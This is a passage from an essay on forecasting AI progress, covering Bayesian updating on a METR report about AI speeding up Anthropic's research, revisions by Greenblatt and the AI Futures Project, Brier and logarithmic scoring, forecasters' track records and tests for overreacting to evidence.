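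If METR is wrong, it is most likely wrong about the cause. Tadepalli largely endorsed the report at first but became less comfortable with it. His doubt is that METR did not rule out compute for experiments as a cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt to calculate that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's help did not change.

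On its own, this doesn't overturn METR's conclusion. Dividing a 1.9-fold acceleration by 1.24 leaves a factor of 1.53, which is more than half of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. The two causes would be equally important if each contributed a factor of about 1.38. Tadepalli thinks they probably are roughly equal, but outsiders don't have the figures for experimental compute needed to check this.

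Tadepalli also doubts the staff surveys. He calculates that if AI really let each researcher work seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speedup of about 1.3 times for researchers and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress.

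The OpenAI question is better because people answering it have to consider what they would lose. But it compares new AI with older AI, so it leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it covers OpenAI, not Anthropic. It is a reason to distrust the largest claims from Anthropic's staff, but it doesn't show that AI contributed little to Anthropic's acceleration.

### What failed to happen

People notice a surprising report more readily than the absence of other evidence that should have accompanied it. If AI's help now determines who leads, the company with the best unreleased models should be pulling away from its competitors, but Google DeepMind has caught up. Tadepalli points out that six months earlier its best public model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was much weaker than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but that its newest models do extremely well on benchmarks.

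Suppose Anthropic's lead had a 50% chance of visibly widening if AI was the main cause of the company's acceleration, and a 25% chance if it wasn't. The fact that the lead didn't visibly widen then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.75, or two thirds. A forecaster who was 60% sure that AI was the main cause would drop to 50%. The drop should be smaller for someone who thinks Anthropic's unreleased models are still far ahead.

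Revenue is a less clear example. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, lists a question from the interview about why revenue growth is slowing if progress has doubled. Much better products should eventually bring in more money. But a comment on the blog Second Thoughts says that the leading companies' revenue has overtaken the forecast in AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress. Revenue can therefore be above an ambitious forecast while growing more slowly than before. The slowdown is hard to use as evidence without a forecast for the growth rate under each hypothesis.

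Naam found that work inside OpenAI had improved more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not released comparable figures. His result and METR's may therefore both be correct, but for different companies.

The running example should also include failures on capability tests, such as Epoch AI's invention test. If an AI had a 20% chance of success by October 2026 under sufficiency and indirect sufficiency, 3% under insufficiency and 10% under the catch-all, the likelihoods of failure are 0.80, 0.80, 0.97 and 0.90. The failure then changes the probabilities from 54%, 34%, 6% and 7% to 53%, 33%, 7% and 7%. This correction is small, but a forecaster who never makes small corrections after failures will end up too confident in scaling.

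Tadepalli calls people's reactions to the METR report "suspiciously asymmetric". One way to test this is to ask how much the opposite result would have changed their forecasts. If someone gave the acceleration a 40% chance and raised some forecast from 50% to 90% after seeing it, then to be consistent they should have been prepared to drop to 23% if it hadn't appeared. If they had given it only a 4% chance, its absence would have lowered their forecast to just 48%. Asymmetric reactions are therefore reasonable after a surprise, but not after a result that someone half expected.

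### Ruling out part of a distribution

When evidence almost eliminates part of a forecast, the forecaster has to decide where to move that part's probability. Readers of the essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* debated this question. The essay argued that 12 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, or a trillion times as much, would probably be enough to build transformative AI with methods that were already known.

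Suppose a reader initially assigns a 20% chance that five or fewer factors of ten are enough, a 50% chance that it takes six to 12, and a 30% chance that it takes more. The essay then convinces the reader that the chance of needing more than 12 is only 10%. The simplest response is to scale up the other two probabilities in proportion.

| Factors of ten needed | Before | Scaled in proportion | If the near range depends on something else |
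|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| 6 to 12 | 50% | 64% | 70% |
| More than 12 | 30% | 10% | 10% |

One reader objected that the 20% should hardly change, because it might rest entirely on the chance that some particular approach works unusually well. An argument that ordinary methods succeed with a trillion times more compute is not evidence for or against that approach.

The objection included an example with two fair coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin is heads. If the first coin is tails, the player scores 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 start at 50%, 25% and 25%. If we learn that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible. Scaling up the other two chances in proportion would raise the chance of scoring 1 to 67%, but the right answer is still 50%, because the second coin can't affect the first.

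The essay's author replied that this is still ordinary updating, because the observation also eliminated the cases where the score was 1 and the second coin was tails. Both sides were right about this. The likelihood of seeing heads on the second coin is 0 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 1, and 1 for a score of 2, so Bayes' rule makes scores of 1 and 2 equally probable. The mistake is to scale up the remaining probabilities in proportion without checking whether the evidence was equally likely under every surviving hypothesis.

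In the compute example, raising the near range to 26% assumes that the essay's evidence was equally likely under the near and middle ranges. Keeping it at 20% assumes that the evidence was 1.4 times as likely under the middle range. The author made a good argument for an increase, which was that the reasons for thinking 12 factors of ten would be enough apply almost as well to 11 or 10, so the evidence also counts against the upper part of the middle range. The objector agreed that the near range should rise somewhat, though not in proportion. Someone who accepts both points should choose a probability between 20% and 26%, closer to 20% if the near range depends on a separate breakthrough.

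The running example contains the same hidden choice. The large revision took probability from insufficiency and divided it 8 to 5 between sufficiency and indirect sufficiency. A paradigm that leads to general catastrophic capability should also be good at AI research, so it is hard to defend the view that the acceleration depended only on how easy AI research is to automate, and not on whether language models can become generally capable. Someone who held that view would use a likelihood of 0.175 for sufficiency, the average of 0.30 and 0.05. Sufficiency would then rise only from 40% to 41%, and indirect sufficiency from 25% to 43%.

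### Greenblatt's revision in August 2025

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought AI progress might jump that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. He thought the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August if both worked well. OpenAI then released GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

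Greenblatt responded by pushing back his forecast for AI that can fully automate AI research. He lowered his probability that it would arrive by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. The last column shows the probabilities he would have reached if he had lowered the near range to 15% and scaled the other ranges in proportion.

| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | Scaled in proportion |
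|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% | 28% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | 57% |

His actual revision moved slightly more probability into the years from 2029 to 2032, which fits his reasoning. The missing jump was evidence against very fast progress, but progress in 2025 was still somewhat faster than the historical trend, so an early plateau also became less likely.

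He explained the lower near-term figure as a chain of steps. AI would first have to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He gave this about a 25% chance by the start of 2028, because the time horizon would have to double every 96 days and he expected it to double about every 170. He thought it would probably take more than a year to get from there to fully automated research engineering, and perhaps another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. He didn't treat the steps as independent, because each could be faster if the previous one came surprisingly early.

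A commenter asked whether one model justified so large a change, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research blog (2025) that the release had only prompted him to write, and that he had based the revision on everything he had seen that year.

Greenblatt revised his forecast well. He had a specific expectation, noticed when it failed, and changed his near-term forecast much more than his long-term one. His odds of automation before 2029 roughly halved, which means he treated the absence of the expected jump as about twice as likely if automation wasn't close as if it was.

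On the day of the deadline, a forecaster cannot tell a late jump from no jump. By February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a wide margin of error, and by November the doubling time was about 110 days. That is closer to the 96 days Greenblatt had considered unlikely than to the 170 he expected. The missed deadline was stronger evidence against a jump by August 2025 than against a jump within the next year. A forecaster can prepare for this by giving separate probabilities for an event happening on time, up to a year late, and not at all.

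### The AI Futures Project's revision in November 2026

The AI Futures Project had also moved its forecasts later in 2025. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original AI 2027 timeline, Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder had moved to late 2029 by January 2026, and co-author Eli Lifland's to early 2032. Part of the change came from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again after METR's time horizon began doubling every four months.

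METR's report then contradicted the assumption about research speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the report implied a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. They had made their latest forecasts less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

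They responded in part by filtering the forecasting model's simulations. The model has many uncertain settings, such as how quickly AI's research judgement improves, and each simulation draws a value for every setting to produce one possible future. Out of 1,000 such futures, fewer than 40 would have an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026. The filter discards futures that don't match METR's estimate, and the forecast dates come from the few that do. This applies Bayes' rule by counting cases, with a likelihood of 1 for the futures that match and 0 for the rest.

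The group compared the filtered model with several simple extrapolations. The milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered forecasting model | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
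| Extending the growth in help per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |

The dates came out later than February when the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because few of the remaining futures had grown that slowly. Overall, all the authors thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

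The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of them use Anthropic's own data, so an error in that data would affect all of those methods. Relying on the growth in staff reports also means assuming that employees' exaggeration stays constant, which nobody has checked.

In the median future that passes the filter, AI's research judgement already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the agents' rejected papers, or with METR's finding that most of Anthropic's gain came from AI assisting people. These futures may therefore have the right acceleration for the wrong reason. Also filtering on research judgement would probably remove many of them and give later dates.

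Zvi Mowshowitz, in his post discussing the update, agreed with its direction but thought it came too late and perhaps went too far. He asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months. He put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the default. He also noted that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the predicted dates dramatically.

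The criticism about timing is largely fair. The 1.5-fold estimate had been public for six weeks before METR's report, so forecasts should already have reflected the size of the acceleration. METR added an outside judgement, based on data that nobody else could inspect, that AI had caused most of the acceleration. A forecaster who distrusted the companies could reasonably have waited for that judgement before making part of the revision, but had no reason to delay all of it until the report came out in November.

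### When a surprise counts against the forecasting model

Filtering assumes that the forecasting model is correct and only its settings are uncertain. When a model gives a 4% chance to something that then happens, the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues explored this possibility, including changes to the model's structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

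Bayes' rule applies to forecasting models just as it does to hypotheses. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in a model that assigned the acceleration a 4% chance, and 20% confident in a rival that assigned it 30%. Multiplying each confidence by the corresponding chance gives 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032 and 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060. The first model's share of the total is 0.032/0.092, so confidence in it falls from 80% to 35%.

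The loss of confidence matters because the same acceleration may imply different timelines under the two models. In a forecasting model where AI rarely speeds up research much until full automation is near, a large speed-up implies that automation is near. In a rival model where large speed-ups are common early on, the same speed-up could come years before automation. Suppose the first model, after filtering, gives a 90% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and the rival gives 30%. Filtering the first model but leaving its weight at 80% would produce a combined forecast of 78%, while the corrected weight of 35% gives 51%.

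This correction works only if there is a specific rival model. A vague suspicion that the model is wrong doesn't predict anything, so it can't gain probability when the model fails. Forecasters can create a rival with little effort by changing the assumption they trust least and running the model again. For the AI Futures Project, that would have been the assumption about early speed-ups, which had accounted for much of its December 2025 move to later dates.

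A model that makes 25 unrelated predictions, each with a 4% chance of being wrong, should be wrong about one of them on average, so a single 4% event isn't always alarming. A failed prediction is more serious when it concerns the part of the model that determines the final dates, as it did here.

Repeated misses in the same direction can also reveal the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes official forecasts in which solar power growth was about to level off, year after year, while it actually continued. A team at Wharton made a similar mistake in early 2026 when it fitted a levelling curve to METR's data, and the next model landed above the curve. If a forecasting model were equally likely to be too high or too low each time, the chance of five misses in a row on the same side would be 1 in 16. Successive forecasts often share an error, which makes such a run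 more likely than that, but a forecaster who keeps missing on one side should still change the assumption responsible instead of only moving the starting point each year.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have missed in both directions. Second Thoughts reported that, by the group's own estimate earlier in 2026, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted for that time. In November, the group calculated that the boost was five months ahead of the scenario. The boost may have grown that quickly, or one of the two estimates could be badly wrong. Since both depend on a quantity that nobody measures well, the forecaster should widen the range of dates as well as move it earlier.

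Even a carefully built model with reasonable parts can give dates that are far too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra's biological anchors fit the progress since 2020 well, and that the hardest parts of the report turned out as well as they could have. Davidson's 2023 update added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, but the median moved only from 2053 to 2043, which now seems late too. A forecaster who finds a model persuasive should still put some probability on rival models with different inputs, and decide how much before the next surprise.

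## Scoring past forecasts and one's own revisions

Nobody will know for years whether the present paradigm can reach general catastrophic capability. Until then, anyone choosing between rival forecasters can only score them on smaller questions, such as next year's benchmark results.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't,

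score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores on all questions. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. On one large set of questions in 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Some authors add the scores for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.

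The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they say so, 0.25 if they say 50%, and 0.30 if they say 100%.

Counting how often someone beat the consensus doesn't reward honesty in the same way. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, imagines ten events that the consensus correctly puts at 90%, and an overconfident forecaster who says 99% for each. If nine happen, the overconfident forecaster is closer than the consensus on those nine but has a worse Brier score overall (0.098 compared with 0.090). Someone known for a few bold calls about AI may also have a worse overall score than the consensus.

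The Brier score barely separates small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second gave the event a tenth of the probability. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It gives the two forecasts 4.6 and 6.9, and this wider gap makes it more useful for forecasts of unlikely disasters.

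Both scores need many questions to distinguish forecasters reliably. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's score will be better by only 0.01 on average. That lead reaches twice its typical random error after about 340 independent questions, and hardly anyone has made that many forecasts about AI.

### How far near-term skill carries over

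Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can check whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Near-term questions are a substitute that can show whether someone is overconfident or keeps missing in the same direction.

Some forecasting skill remains when the deadline is further away. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But 2036 is ten years away, much further than 300 days.

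The best evidence on AI comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 specialists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI, so choosing the most accurate participants wouldn't favor either the worried or the unworried side. Short-run skill might still help with long-term questions, but there are no long-term outcomes yet to test this.

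Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a similar result from a survey of 421 people. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected this later. People can agree about next year's scores even if they disagree about what the scores mean. A good near-term record is therefore a reason to trust someone's forecasting habits, but only a weak reason to adopt their view of scaling.

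### The record on AI

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Their forecasts were more accurate on two tests of image and video recognition.

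The 2022 tournament repeated the error. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

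The institute now surveys a standing panel of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant. Levent Alpöge and Claude solved one of these problems in November 2026 by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

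In April 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier, and the panel's expectations had risen only a little. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

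Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI researchers did better overall but still underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

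Todd's forecasts were mixed. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. His forecast of six hours for METR's 80% horizon looked about right.

Ajeya Cotra's record shows how hard it is to correct an error by the right amount. In January 2026, she forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. A few weeks later, she replaced that forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours fits the first forecast much better, but her later guess was about tasks like the old ones, so it may not have been worse.

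She also made ten predictions about specific achievements, giving five an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and five a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of 13 August. AI had finished a Pokémon game and got a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a passable visual novel and had arguably done publishable mathematics, but it was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

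Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. A simple count of successes supports this less clearly. Her probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if successes arrive evenly. Three or four had happened by then.

### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd's claim holds for most forecasts of benchmarks and revenue. It is weaker for other subjects and for forecasters who already expected rapid progress. Half of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

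| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

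This group was close on three of the five benchmarks, though slightly too optimistic on one of those three. Its forecasts were far too low for revenue and too high for public concern. It gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "High", and OpenAI did. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

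Earlier forecasts also have a mixed record. Open Philanthropy analyzed a Metaculus forecasting tournament and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark performance but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of publications. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of 352 AI scientists and judged the overall forecast "just right".

Changing which questions are scored can reverse the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the most prominent public predictions, and four of the five it had settled by September 2026 were wrong because they overestimated how quickly AI would advance. One was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen by an anonymous website are weak evidence about forecasters in general, but Todd also chose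 which questions to score, and he was one of the forecasters he scored.

Questions with clear answers also favor AI. Cotra notes that she picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI systems. The least accurate forecasts were mostly about mathematics and programming, where answers are easiest to check.

Those misses are also correlated. FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium Prize problems all depend on mathematical reasoning, which improved rapidly once companies expanded reinforcement learning. Someone who didn't foresee that change would have got all three wrong for the same reason. Todd traces many of his own errors to a single doubt about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last.

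Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about clean energy, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Given this record, a forecaster should raise forecasts of scores on checkable tasks, especially generalists' forecasts. The record gives much less reason to change forecasts about employment, messy work or original research. Estimates of the overall pace depend on what one counts. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, although earlier in 2026 its creators estimated that AI's boost to research was far behind the scenario.

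### Expecting to be more worried later

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. He also gave a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI agents would exist by then. These figures meant that if the agents arrived, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding such a catastrophe. But when he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that confidence implied. So, without waiting for the agents to arrive, he decided that 5% was too low and soon more than doubled it.

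Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of general catastrophic capability by 2036. They also give a 70% chance that AI will complete month-long projects by 2028. They expect to raise their estimate to 60% if that happens and lower it to 20% if it doesn't. The average is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%, so they should already be at 48%. If that seems too high, they should reconsider how they would react to the projects.

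The rule also implies that the chance of a probability ever growing to *x* times its present size is at most 1/*x*. Someone whose probability is 5% should give at most a 25% chance that it will ever reach 20%. A sceptic who says 1%, but would say 10% after one more impressive model, must think there is at most a 10% chance of seeing such a model.

A forecaster can still think an increase is likely without having made a mistake, because the rule concerns the average change, not the most likely direction. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers' chance of dying is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign only if there is no waterfall. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%. The 20% chance that they see the sign, and their estimate falls to zero, balances this. Someone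 who thinks powerful AI is likely, but probably safe, may be in a similar position.

Forecasts with a deadline often drift downwards for a related reason. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within five years and is equally likely to occur in any year if it hasn't happened yet. As each year passes without the event, the forecast should fall to 43%, 34%, 24%, 13% and finally zero. Lewis argues that a steady drift like this is poor evidence of bad updating. Checking calibration over many questions is a better test. If a forecaster's first estimates are calibrated but later ones are increasingly underconfident, the forecaster is probably updating too slowly.

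### Testing for too much movement

It is also possible to test whether someone changes their mind too much, even without knowing what the right probabilities were. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. For someone who updates correctly, on average,

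sum of squared changes = fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

In their example, a person watches two fair coin tosses and forecasts the probability of two heads. The forecast starts at 25%, where the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or zero, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first coin is tails, it falls to zero, for a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

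Suppose a forecaster's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.2, then 0.6, then 0.9. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.34. The uncertainty falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. The forecaster moved about twice as much as the fall in uncertainty would justify on average, which suggests overreaction.

But it is a weak sign, because the equality holds only on average. A perfect updater who starts at 0.5 could fall to 0.2, climb back to 0.6 and then reach 0.9 up to 14% of the time. For a single path starting at 0.5, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement above about 2 is enough to reject correct updating with 95% confidence, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.3. This path's movement of 0.34 is far below both. They recommend the ordinary statistical version of the test only for records with a total movement of at least 3, which would take about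 nine paths like this one.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events and found that their forecasts moved about 20% too much on average. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, so excess movement seems to be a personal habit that a forecaster could correct.

Whether people overreact or underreact may depend on the strength of the evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone following AI news gets weak evidence nearly every week and strong evidence perhaps a few times a year. They could overreact to model launches and still underreact to a result like METR's report on Anthropic, and the two errors might partly cancel in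 the total.

### Kokotajlo's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts moved from about 2027 to about 2030 and back within two years, which can look like overreaction.

| When | Date | What the date referred to |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 | The main events in the *AI 2027* scenario |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Median for a superhuman coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | An "intelligence explosion" |

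The three dates aren't directly comparable. Todd points out that *AI 2027* described the most likely course of events, which came earlier than its creators' median forecast. Part of the move to late 2029 therefore reflects a change in the kind of forecast. The dates also refer to different milestones, a superhuman coder and an intelligence explosion.

Even three medians for the same milestone wouldn't be enough for the test. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of changing averages could come from a perfect updater if we don't know how uncertain the person was each time. Medians have the same problem. A three-year move is large for someone who was sure of the date to within a year, but small for someone whose range covered two decades.

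The test would work on Kokotajlo's probability that a superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that it went from 45% to 20% and then to 55%. The movement is 0.185, and the uncertainty is the same at the end as at the start, so all of the movement is excess. But a perfect updater could show a fall and recovery at least this large up to 25% of the time. Many people publish AI timelines, so a few such paths should appear even if everyone updates well, and those are the ones that attract attention.

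We can learn more from the reasons for each change than from the sequence of forecasts. Kokotajlo's group explained its November revision by an acceleration that was very unlikely under its own model, and a surprise that large can justify a large revision. Twenty of Kokotajlo's forecasts, stated as probabilities with the date and reason for every change, would be much better evidence about how he updates.

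### Keeping a record

A forecaster can build such a record in about an hour a month.

1. Write down ten to twenty questions with deadlines, including some about messy work and real-world effects. Ask someone who disagrees with you to choose half of them.
2. Save the exact wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the institute's panel had predicted what share of panelists would later choose each scenario for AI progress, and that the report presented these shares as probabilities. The institute then revised the report.
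3. Give each question a probability under every hypothesis, as well as an overall one. For any change, note the date, the old and new figures, and the evidence responsible. Never overwrite an old entry.
4. When a question resolves, compare your Brier score with two simple rules, that nothing changes and that the recent trend continues. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either.
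5. Get a second forecast from an AI system. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best ones now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, though nobody knows how well this carries over to unusual ones.
6. Once a year, add up the squared changes across all questions and compare the total with the fall in uncertainty. Until the total reaches about 3, treat any difference as a hint.
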